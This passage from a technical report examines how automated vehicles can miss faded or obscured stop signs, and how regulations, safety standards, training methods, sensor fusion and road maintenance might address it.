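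The rules are still developing. The UN's expert group on automated driving was due to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the agenda published by GlobalAutoRegs included end-to-end systems and the competent driver benchmark. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a separate group plans to submit a reference document on AI in vehicles in June 2027. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the two regulations but called them the beginning of a framework rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

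### Euro NCAP and China

Euro NCAP tests new cars and publishes star ratings for buyers. A car can go on sale with a poor rating or none, so the pressure on manufacturers is commercial. In the protocols that took effect in 2026, speed assistance counts towards a category called Safe Driving, and the assessment includes driving on public roads. This exposes a system to more variety than three new signs on a track, but it measures performance on worn signs only if the route has enough of them and the assessors count them separately.

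Rating schemes can also influence the law. The EU's automated driving rules allow authorities to use Euro NCAP's pedestrian and cyclist scenarios as guidance. If Euro NCAP awarded points for recognising worn signs, regulators could use its test instead of designing their own.

China comes closest to having a standard test for stop signs. GB/T 41798-2022, a recommended national standard for testing automated driving functions on a track, includes a junction with a stop sign and a stop line. A car could pass this test by responding to the stop line alone, without recognising the sign. China is also writing a national regulation based on the UN text. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the regulation would contain additional and more detailed provisions. The regulation could therefore turn the UN's general duties into specific sign tests.

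### The United States: certify first, investigate later

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no federal agency approves a car before it goes on sale. The standards cover areas such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but none requires a vehicle to recognise a stop sign. NHTSA studied how 81 of the standards apply to new vehicle designs, especially automated ones, and asked for public comments in a *Notice and Request for Comment*. Because that work concerns how existing standards apply, it would not by itself create a test of perception.

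Once a car is on the road, NHTSA can investigate it and require a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. It can do this without a sign recognition standard, as the Waymo school bus recall shows, but it needs evidence of a problem. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated and driver assistance systems, and in 2026 it sought to renew that requirement in a form it said would reduce the reporting burden. A car that misses a faded stop sign without hitting anything may not appear in these reports.

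NHTSA published its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) on the draft global regulation in January 2026, before the UN forum's vote. A vote in favour doesn't change US law. A country that has signed the 1998 agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the text, but it may conclude that it can't and explain why.

Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests products, responded that the draft had merits but could cause problems in the American system. Under the UN text, regulators would review the safety case and run tests to confirm it. The organisation warned that if the United States adopted the safety case without an independent check, the manufacturer alone would decide whether its system was safe enough. It also asked for reports to include the distance driven. For missed stop signs, the equivalent measure of exposure would be the number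 of stop signs the car encountered.

The organisation cites its own survey of 2,130 US adults, in which 59% strongly supported and another 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles. The question was about detecting vehicles, people and objects as well as a human driver would. It did not mention worn signs, but such a test could include them.

### A faded stop sign under ISO 21448

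If a car fails to stop at a faded stop sign, its camera, computer and software may all be working as designed. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic safety in cars, deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a corrupted memory chip. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards that arise without a fault. The EU's automated driving rules also cover such hazards, including risks from missed detections and from road infrastructure, and require assessors to know the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448.

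The standard calls a weakness in the system a functional insufficiency, and a circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition. Here the insufficiency is the detector's dependence on red, and the triggering condition is a sign whose red has faded.

Engineers first define what the car should do, which in this case is to recognise a stop sign from at least 39 metres away at 50 km/h. The hazard is that the car enters the junction without stopping. Engineers then ask how serious the harm could be and whether anyone could prevent it. A side collision can be fatal, and while a driver might brake in time in a car with driver assistance, a driverless car has no driver to do so.

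Next they look for conditions that could cause the miss. They can work forwards from the detector's limits, by asking what makes red disappear, or backwards from recorded failures. The condition has to be precise enough for an engineer to reproduce and test, such as "a background saturation below 0.5 in daylight, seen from 40 metres" rather than "a faded sign". Combinations of conditions matter too, such as a faded sign whose outline is also hidden.

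To estimate the risk, engineers can multiply the rate of the hazardous behaviour by the probabilities that lead from it to harm:

deaths per hour = missed signs per hour × P(conflict) × P(collision given conflict) × P(death given collision)

Suppose a driverless car passes ten stop signs an hour, 1% of them are faded, and it misses 5% of the faded ones. It then misses 0.005 signs an hour, or one every 200 hours. Suppose also that another road user is in the way 2% of the time, that nobody manages to avoid the collision in 20% of those cases, and that 1% of the collisions are fatal. The result is

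0.005 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

This risk, from faded signs alone, is twice the EU's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ for all causes together. (All the figures except the EU's limit are invented.) If the manufacturer allocates 1% of that limit to faded signs, it must reduce the risk 200-fold, so the car may miss no more than 0.025% of faded signs, or one in 4,000.

The manufacturer can improve the detector, add another source of information or keep the car away from roads with poor signs. It then has to show that the change worked. By the rule used earlier for tests without a failure, showing a miss rate below one in 4,000 requires testing about 12,000 different faded signs without a miss. If there is one faded sign for every ten hours of driving, that would take 120,000 hours, and the 2,500 hours of recordings that Lazar and colleagues used would contain about 250 faded signs.

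A map can make the task easier. If the camera misses 5% of faded signs and the map independently lacks 0.5% of them, both fail on 0.025%. Showing that the camera's rate is below 5% takes only 60 signs without a miss, and showing that the map's is below 0.5% takes 600. Independence is plausible because a faded sign has usually stood for years, long enough for a mapmaker to find it. But if the mapmaker finds signs with the same kind of detector, the map may lack exactly the signs that the camera misses, and both would then fail on far more than 0.025%.

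ISO 21448 also requires a search for conditions that nobody has thought of. It sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Faded paint is an unknown hazard until someone considers it. It then becomes a known hazard and, after a successful remedy, a known condition that the car can handle. Long drives on varied roads help to find other unknown hazards, provided that someone compares what the car detected with what was there.

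Testing continues after release because roads change. If an authority replaces its signs less often and the share of faded signs rises from 1% to 2%, the estimated risk doubles even though the software is the same.

Assuming that another road user is in the way 10% of the time instead of 2% makes the calculated risk five times as high. ISO 21448 doesn't supply the probabilities or set an acceptable level of risk, so two manufacturers could follow it properly and reach different conclusions about the same detector.

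### What ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 add

ISO 21448 applies to any sensor or software. ISO/PAS 8800, *Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), gives more detail on how a network's training data can create an insufficiency. It treats a dataset as part of the system, with its own safety requirements that engineers specify, check and maintain as they would for a component.

For example, the earlier two-cue model began to classify a pale octagon as a stop sign when just under 10% of the stop signs in training had faded. A manufacturer whose detector behaved similarly could require that share of faded stop signs in its dataset. It could also require other faded red signs, so that pink doesn't become a new shortcut for "stop", and keep all photographs of a given sign in the same set, either training or test. An assessor could then check the dataset against these requirements before anyone drives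 the car. Even if the dataset met them, showing that the network had learned the right rule would still take a test.

The standard UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover. Its development was led by Phil Koopman, the engineer who disputed Waymo's explanation of its recall. In a safety case, a manufacturer makes a claim, argues for it and supplies evidence. It might claim that its car stops at worn signs within its operational design domain, argue that the camera and map rarely fail together, and support this with tests of both. The standard lists many topics to consider, which makes it harder to overlook a difficult one, and calls for an independent assessment.

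UL 4600 also calls for measurements that would reveal a false claim once the cars are in use. One such measurement is the share of mapped stop signs that the camera failed to detect. A fleet could collect it on every trip, including trips where the map prevented a mistake. A sudden rise in one district might mean its signs were fading.

Both documents are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them, and neither sets a minimum score for faded signs.

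### Fixed tests against safety cases

A fixed test lets anyone compare two cars. The 90% figure in the EU's speed assistance rules means the same for every manufacturer, and another laboratory can repeat the procedure. But manufacturers know in advance what the test contains, so they can concentrate their training on it. If the test uses only clean signs, a car gets no credit for recognising faded or partly hidden ones.

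Choosing test conditions at random can reduce this problem. Suppose an authority keeps a library of 200 sign conditions, including many kinds of wear and occlusion, and draws 20 at random on the day of the test. If a car fails in ten of the 200 conditions, the authority has about a two in three chance of drawing at least one of them. A manufacturer could still train for the whole library, but that training would cover many kinds of worn and partly hidden signs. However, different cars would face different conditions, which would make their results harder to compare.

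A safety case suits automated driving because it can cover every road a car will use, which no list of tests could do, and the manufacturer can update it when the software changes. However, the manufacturer chooses the scenarios, the evidence and often the measure of success. If it never considers faded signs, the document may contain no sign of the omission, and outsiders may not be able to check for it. Under the EU's automated driving rules, the manufacturer keeps the detailed hazard analysis and has to make it available only to the authority for inspection.

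Consumer Reports' concern about unreviewed safety cases therefore applies most where nobody outside the company has to examine them. It applies less in the EU, where an authority reviews the documents and watches the car drive. Even there, the outcome depends on whether the assessor thinks to ask about worn signs.

The EU rules partly address this by requiring a manufacturer to show that its system does not increase risk, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. The scenario requirement works like worst-group accuracy, so the result depends on how the manufacturer divides up the scenarios. If it treats "junction with a stop sign" as one scenario, results for faded signs are averaged with those for all other stop signs. An authority could prevent this by making "junction with a faded stop sign" a separate scenario and publishing every manufacturer's result on the same set of signs.

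## What makes sign recognition hold up when signs change?

A manufacturer whose detector misses faded stop signs can train the network differently or add a safeguard outside it, such as a stored map. A road authority can also replace the signs.

### Collecting the signs a detector misses

The most direct remedy is to train on more of the signs that cause errors. Tesla was doing this by 2020, when Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, showed part of its collection of unusual stop signs at a conference. *How Tesla Teaches Cars to Stop* (2020), a blog post by Roboflow, which sells computer vision tools, describes what he showed. Some signs were partly hidden or had no post. Others exempted certain drivers or applied only some of the time, such as a sign on a swinging gate or in a road worker's hand. The images came from Tesla's own cars, and the team put as much work into the test set as into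 the training set. The blog post gives no error rates from before and after, so it doesn't show how well the method worked.

Developers still collect targeted data. Waymo recorded light patterns from Austin's school buses in December 2025, but it has not published results from that session. Qualcomm's 2026 system labels how much of each sign is hidden and whether the sign is readable, which makes useful images easier to find. The best evidence that targeted data works comes from Luo and colleagues, whose training examples made research models stop far more often at stop signs.

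Finding enough faded signs takes a lot of staff time. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 stop signs, 100 of them faded. The developer needs 1,000 more faded signs to reach the 10% share at which the earlier two-cue model began to recognise pale octagons. If 1% of stop signs on the road are faded, staff would have to look through about 100,000 random images of stop signs to find them.

A map can reduce this work if cars send back only the images taken where the map shows a stop sign but the camera found none. In an invented example where the camera misses 45% of faded signs and 1% of clear ones, about 31% of the returned images show a faded sign. Staff then need to check only about 3,200 images, but the cars must pass about 220,000 stop signs to collect them. This method can't find signs that are missing from the map.

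Simulated images cost even less to produce. In *Impact Analysis of Data Drift Towards The Development of Safety-Critical Automotive System*, Hossain, Ahammed and colleagues (2024) trained one detector on ordinary scenes from the CARLA simulator and another on a mixture that included tilted signs, poor light and bad weather. On altered scenes, precision was 58.27% for the first detector and 97.5% for the second. However, the second had 4,296 training images and the first only 1,613, so some of the gain may come from the extra images. The test had just four images of each sign, all from the same simulator, and the changes did not include fading.

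### Altering clean images

Engineers can also alter clean photographs during training. They can shift an image's colours by a random amount each time the network processes it, or cover a randomly chosen part of the image. The correct label stays the same, so training penalises a network that depends on whatever the change removed.

In the two-cue model, suppose masks hide the outline, but not the colour, in a third of all training images. The penalty for a missing octagon then shrinks from −2.20 to −0.85, while a visible octagon still adds 2.20. The model becomes more tolerant of hidden outlines but not of fading, because the penalty for missing red is still −4.55.

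A colour change can also fail to reproduce the effect of fading. The table compares fading with three colour changes applied to the red from the earlier example, (180, 30, 40).

| Change to the sign | Background colour | Saturation | Letters minus background |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (180, 30, 40) | 0.83 | +154 |
| Hue rotated by 120 degrees | (40, 180, 30) | 0.83 | +109 |
| Half the colour removed | (128, 53, 58) | 0.59 | +154 |
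| Background mixed half and half with faded red | (190, 85, 90) | 0.55 | +113 |
| Fully faded | (200, 140, 140) | 0.30 | +72 |

Rotating the hue turns the sign green. A network trained on such images may learn to accept green stop signs, which hardly exist, and to ignore colour differences that distinguish other signs. Removing half the colour comes closer, but the letters keep all their contrast. The mixture imitates both effects of fading. A developer could apply it with

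new background = (1 − t) × original red + t × faded red

where t is a random number between 0 and 1. The letters and the street stay unchanged. This requires an outline of the red area in each image and measurements of how real signs fade. Other red signs need the same treatment, or pink becomes a shortcut for "stop".

Resemblance matters for hidden signs too, as Gimaletdinova and colleagues found with their pasted squares and stripes.

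### Networks that rely on edges

Another approach is to make the network rely less on colour in general. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, did this with event cameras, which record only changes in brightness and so respond mostly to edges. They used an existing network trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, as a "teacher". A second network, the "student", learned from the ordinary colour versions of the same photographs. Its training minimised

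0.8 × error on the correct labels + 1.8 × difference from the teacher's probabilities

The second term pushes the student's outputs towards those of a network trained without colour. For comparison, Kihara and colleagues trained other networks of the same design, some as students of different teachers and some by other methods. The table gives their accuracy on ordinary photographs, on greyscale versions, and on versions with the hue rotated, averaged over ten rotations (one of which leaves the image unchanged).

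| Training method | Ordinary | Greyscale | Hue rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.9% | 62.4% | 61.8% |
| Event-camera teacher | 69.7% | 64.6% | 65.4% |
| Teacher trained on edge drawings | 71.2% | 65.1% | 66.1% |
| Teacher trained on greyscale photographs | 74.6% | 69.5% | plotted only |
| Teacher trained on ordinary photographs | 74.7% | 63.0% | plotted only |
| Added photographs with altered textures | 72.2% | 62.5% | 62.3% |
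| Adversarial training | 66.0% | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The event-camera teacher made the student less sensitive to colour, but the student gained only about 2 points on greyscale images and lost 4 on ordinary ones. It would be the better choice only if at least about two thirds of the images had no colour. The greyscale teacher's student gained 6.5 points on greyscale images and lost almost nothing on ordinary ones, compared with a student whose teacher used ordinary photographs. If colour is the cue that will disappear, a greyscale teacher seems a better choice than an event-camera teacher.

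Adversarial training, which uses images with tiny changes chosen to cause errors, protected the network against such changes but made it much more dependent on colour. Training on altered textures roughly doubled the network's tendency to rely on shape rather than texture, but barely changed its accuracy on greyscale images. A developer therefore can't assume that a network that relies more on shape than texture will recognise faded signs.

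Kihara and colleagues did not test road signs. Their event-trained network was also sensitive to low contrast and to broken outlines. Fading roughly halves a stop sign's contrast in the earlier example, and a branch interrupts its outline, so the method could make some of these signs harder to recognise. Training such a student network took about a day and a half on a server with eight processors. The finished network is no larger than a standard one, so it needs no extra computation in the car.

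### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, which lets a network ignore a rare kind of sign. A group-robust objective minimises the largest average loss over any group. For a network with weights θ and three groups of signs, training looks for the θ that minimises

max [ L_clean(θ), L_faded(θ), L_hidden(θ) ]

where each L is the average loss on the images in that group. Take two candidate networks and a training set in which 94% of the signs are clean, 1% are faded and 5% are partly hidden (all figures invented):

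| Network | Clean | Faded | Hidden | Average over all images | Largest group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.051 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.076 | 0.35 |

Ordinary training selects A, even though a loss of 1.20 corresponds to a confidence of only about 0.30 in the correct label. The group-robust objective selects B, which is slightly worse on clean signs but much better on faded ones.

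The software gives each group a weight and, after each batch, multiplies it by e^(ηL), where η sets how fast the weights change. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If network A starts with equal weights and η is 1, one step raises the faded group's weight from 33% to 57%, so those few images then influence training more than all the others combined.

Training that focuses on the group of signs with the highest loss can go wrong in two ways. First, a large network can memorise 100 faded signs, which brings their training loss close to zero without improving recognition of other faded signs. Developers therefore need a separate set of faded signs to decide when to stop training. Second, if the group of partly hidden signs includes some that nobody could identify, its loss stays high whatever the network learns, and training keeps focusing on that group instead of the others. Labels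 like Qualcomm's for unreadable signs would let developers remove those images before training.

### When nobody has labelled the damage

Most street images have no label for fading, but a developer can train an ordinary network first and use the training images it gets wrong as a substitute for the group of faded signs. Some of those images count as wrong only because their labels are incorrect. Suppose that among 10,000 stop signs, the first network's predictions differ from the labels for 80 faded signs and 90 mislabelled ones. More than half of the substitute group is then annotation errors, and giving the group extra weight trains the network to repeat those errors.

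Engineers can use a small number of labelled images to find a shortcut inside a trained network and reduce its effect. *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the signals from the layer just before the network's final decision. A second, much smaller network (a sparse autoencoder) converts these signals into a longer list in which most entries are close to zero, so that each entry tends to represent a single feature. The researchers measure how strongly each entry correlates with the presence of the shortcut in a few labelled images. They set the 1% of entries with the highest correlations to zero, then convert the list back into signals that the original network uses for its final decision.

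They tested this on skin photographs in which half of the benign growths, but only 0.5% of the malignant ones, appeared with a coloured bandage. With 25 labelled images from each of four groups, the method raised one network's worst-group accuracy from 33.5% to 74.9%. Retraining the network's last layer with the same labels gave 20.6%, and needed 200 images per group to reach 73%. With an older network on photographs of birds, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 20.2% to only 41.2%, while retraining the last layer reached 58.4%.

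Ahsan and colleagues did not test road signs either. Muting the entries that respond to a bandage removes the signal that misleads the network, but a faded sign causes an error because red is missing. Muting the entries for red could make every clean stop sign look faded to the rest of the network. Engineers would instead have to mute entries that respond to paleness, if any exist, or set the entries for red to the value they have on a clean sign.

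Engineers can't rely on any of these methods for damage that nobody anticipated. The group-robust objective can't reduce the loss on a group that has no images, and engineers can't label a feature that nobody has thought of. A network that uses several cues may still recognise the sign. If it doesn't, the car depends on safeguards outside the network.

### Combining frames and remembering signs

A camera records the same sign in dozens of frames, and the rule for combining them matters most when the sign is hard to recognise. Suppose a detector recognises a faded sign in 30% of frames, independently each time. A majority vote over five frames then succeeds only 16% of the time, which is worse than using a single frame. A rule that accepts the sign after one detection succeeds 99.9% of the time over 20 frames. But if the detector reports a sign that isn't there in 1% of frames, the same rule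 will accept a false sign 18% of the time over 20 frames.

Real frames are not independent, so voting misses a sign that is too faded for the detector throughout the approach. Voting can also fail when a sign is hidden. *Modular Traffic Sign Recognition applied to on-vehicle real-time visual detection* (2009) tested whether an early system recognised each speed limit sign before the car passed it. The system failed to do so for about 11% of the signs in French driving videos, mostly because noise or an obstruction kept it from separating the digits. In *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*, Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2025) combined voting over frames with three other defences. Together, the four defences cut the success rate of attacks on sign and light recognition from 37.4% to 18.2%, but this figure doesn't isolate the effect of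 voting.

Some commercial cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears from view. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent models from popular brands, without revealing which car was which. They showed each stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, then drove the car past the place where the sign had stood. They repeated each test three times.

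All three cars that could recognise speed limit signs kept the sign on their displays every time, even after a minute. Of the two that could recognise stop signs, one kept the sign on its display until it had passed the spot and the other never did. Wang and colleagues judged memory by the display, so the second car may have stored the sign without showing it.

Memory of this kind would help with failures like the one in NIST's road test, where confidence dropped sharply partway through the approach. It would not help with a sign the car never recognised. It can also keep a sign in memory after it no longer applies, for instance when a road worker turns a board from "stop" to "slow".

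### Maps, lidar and second opinions

A stored map usually contains a sign old enough to have faded, but not a temporary stop sign put up that morning. It can also contain a sign that the authority has since removed, so the car may stop for no reason and surprise the driver behind.

Lidar doesn't depend on paint colour, so it can still detect the plate of a faded sign, but it has trouble resolving fine details of shape. If its beams are 0.2 degrees apart (an invented figure), the points are 14 cm apart at 40 metres, and only about five fit across a stop sign 76 cm wide. That may be too few to tell the octagonal stop sign from a round sign of the same size.

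Cameras and lidar also tend to miss the same objects. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector over 187,544 labelled objects from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The objects included vehicles, pedestrians and traffic cones, but not signs. The table shows the share of objects each detector missed. The last column is the product of the two miss rates, which is the share both would have missed if their errors were independent.

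| Distance | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

Overall, the two detectors missed the same object about one and a half times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The excess appears at every distance, so it isn't only because distant objects are hard for both. The miss rates look alarming partly because the test also counted an object as missed when a detector found it but placed it too far from its true position.

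The same figures show the limits of using disagreement as a warning. In 62.2% of cases, at least one detector missed the object, and in half of those cases both missed it, so there was no disagreement to notice. Similarly, NIST's five camera detectors agreed closely while missing a stop sign.

Combining the two sensors more carefully can help a little. Cao and colleagues mapped where around the car each sensor tends to be reliable and added this map to four existing detectors that use both. This raised average precision by up to 1.3 points out of 100 and took two to three hours of processor time.

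### Slowing down and asking for help

A slower car can recognise a sign later and still stop. An ordinary stop takes about 39 metres from 50 km/h but only about 16 from 30 km/h. If a parked van hides the sign until the last 16 metres, only the slower car can stop in time. Driving the last 100 metres at 30 km/h instead of 50 takes about five seconds longer.

The car needs a trigger to slow down, though. The map might show a junction where the camera has found no sign, or the detector might report a possible sign with a confidence of 0.4. If the junction is not on the map and the detector doesn't report even a possible sign, nothing will trigger the slowdown.

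Remote help has a similar limitation, because a car that confidently misses a sign does not request help. A car travelling at 50 km/h also covers about 140 metres during a ten-second wait for an answer, so it must slow down or stop before requesting one. Remote workers can also make mistakes, as one did in the Austin school bus incident.

### Do vision-language models remove the problem?

Vision-language models, which take in images and text, are trained on far more varied material than a traffic sign dataset, so they might recognise a faded stop sign from general knowledge. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) points out that most tests of these models for driving have used clean or narrowly controlled images.

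General models that haven't been trained on signs are poor at naming them. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, three of these models chose the correct sign class out of 454 between 7% and 18% of the time. *SignReasoner* (2026) tested general models on describing complex signs, such as direction and lane signs, and the best reached 68.0%. A stop sign is much easier, but these results show that general knowledge doesn't replace training on signs.

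After training, the best vision-language model has an advantage with unusual signs. On classes with fewer than 40 test images, CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, scored 92.9%, compared with 87.8% for the best conventional network. But LLaVA, another vision-language model, lost more accuracy than the best conventional network on very small, unclear images (4.8 points compared with 3.4).

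The text input also creates a new kind of distribution shift. A version of CLIP trained with only sign names scored 95.5%, but its score dropped to 67.4% on the same images when the researchers added descriptions of the scene and the traffic rule to the text.

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on driving questions with clean images, with 15 kinds of image damage and with no image. The models often gave plausible answers without an image, and existing scoring methods rated these about as highly as answers to clean images. One reason is that the questions can be easy to guess. In the dataset the researchers started from, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about what the car would do next. A model asked whether to stop at a junction could likewise answer "yes" if most junctions in its training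 data had stop signs. The 12 models mentioned image damage only when asked about it directly.

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on five newer models. Two were made for driving: DriveFusionQA, which answers questions, and Nvidia's Alpamayo, which can also plan a path. The table gives their accuracy on questions about objects in street scenes, such as how many there are and where they are.

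| Model | Clean | Glare | Fog | Motion blur | Lens partly obscured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 41.5% | 40.9% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% | 29.8% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 36.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% | 37.2% | 42.3% | 39.8% | 44.7% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% | 36.4% | 37.7% | 36.3% | 37.2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% | 45.1% | 47.4% | 44.2% | 43.6% |

Alpamayo was the most accurate on clean images and lost accuracy under every kind of damage. DriveFusionQA did slightly better on damaged images than on clean ones, which suggests that many of its answers depended little on what the image showed.

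Qwen's confidence gave no warning of its errors. Under glare, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 49.5 to 63.4 points. If it was overconfident throughout, as gaps this large suggest, its average confidence stayed above 90% while its accuracy fell by 12.6 points. A car programmed to slow down or request help only when confidence is low would not have done so.

Mammen and colleagues also tried a method that highlights the parts of an image the model attends to most. It raised Alpamayo's accuracy on these questions by 3 to 9 points but lowered it on questions about distance and direction. When Noe and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason in steps about partly hidden signs, its average score rose from 4.94 to 5.33 out of 10. Splitting the task among three specialised copies of the model lowered the score to 3.41.

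The models in Mammen's test have at most about 10 billion parameters, which is small enough for a car's computer, and larger ones may do better. The questions tested how well the models understood a scene, not how well they drove, and neither that study nor the one by Xie and colleagues scored worn stop signs separately. End-to-end driving models may also fail to respond to a faded sign, since the six in *Beyond the Leaderboard* hardly changed their paths for a pedestrian.

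### Repairing the road

Replacing a faded sign or cutting back a hedge that hides a sign helps human drivers and every vehicle, including older cars that no longer receive software updates. A new sign keeps its colour for about ten years, the limit that Bischoff and Bullock recommend for red signs in Indiana. A hedge may need cutting again after a single season.

This example uses invented prices to compare the costs of replacing signs earlier and cutting back plants. Suppose an authority has 10,000 red signs and replaces 6.9% of them a year, the rate Rasdorf and colleagues estimated for all signs in North Carolina. A ten-year limit would require 1,000 replacements a year instead of 690. At $200 each, the extra 310 would cost $62,000 a year. If plants obscure 5% of the signs and each of those signs needs one $60 cut a year to stay clear, cutting would cost $30,000 a year.

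At these prices, replacing a sign costs $20 per year of use, while cutting back the plants around one costs $60. Replacement stays cheaper per sign unless a new sign costs more than ten times as much as a cut. Cutting has the lower total here only because fewer signs need it. On a wooded rural network, where plants might obscure 15% of signs, cutting would cost $90,000.

Signs hidden by parked vans need a different measure, such as a parking ban. In the earlier example, banning parking in the last 13 metres before the sign would make it visible from 39 metres. The ban would require painted road markings, the removal of a few parking spaces, and enforcement.

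Repairs can't keep every sign readable, because snow can cover one in an hour and graffiti can appear overnight. Manufacturers also don't control council budgets, so their cars still need to cope with signs in poor condition. However, manufacturers can help authorities find these signs by sharing the images their fleets collect where the camera missed a mapped stop sign. Authorities could use the locations as an inspection list and send crews to the worst signs first.
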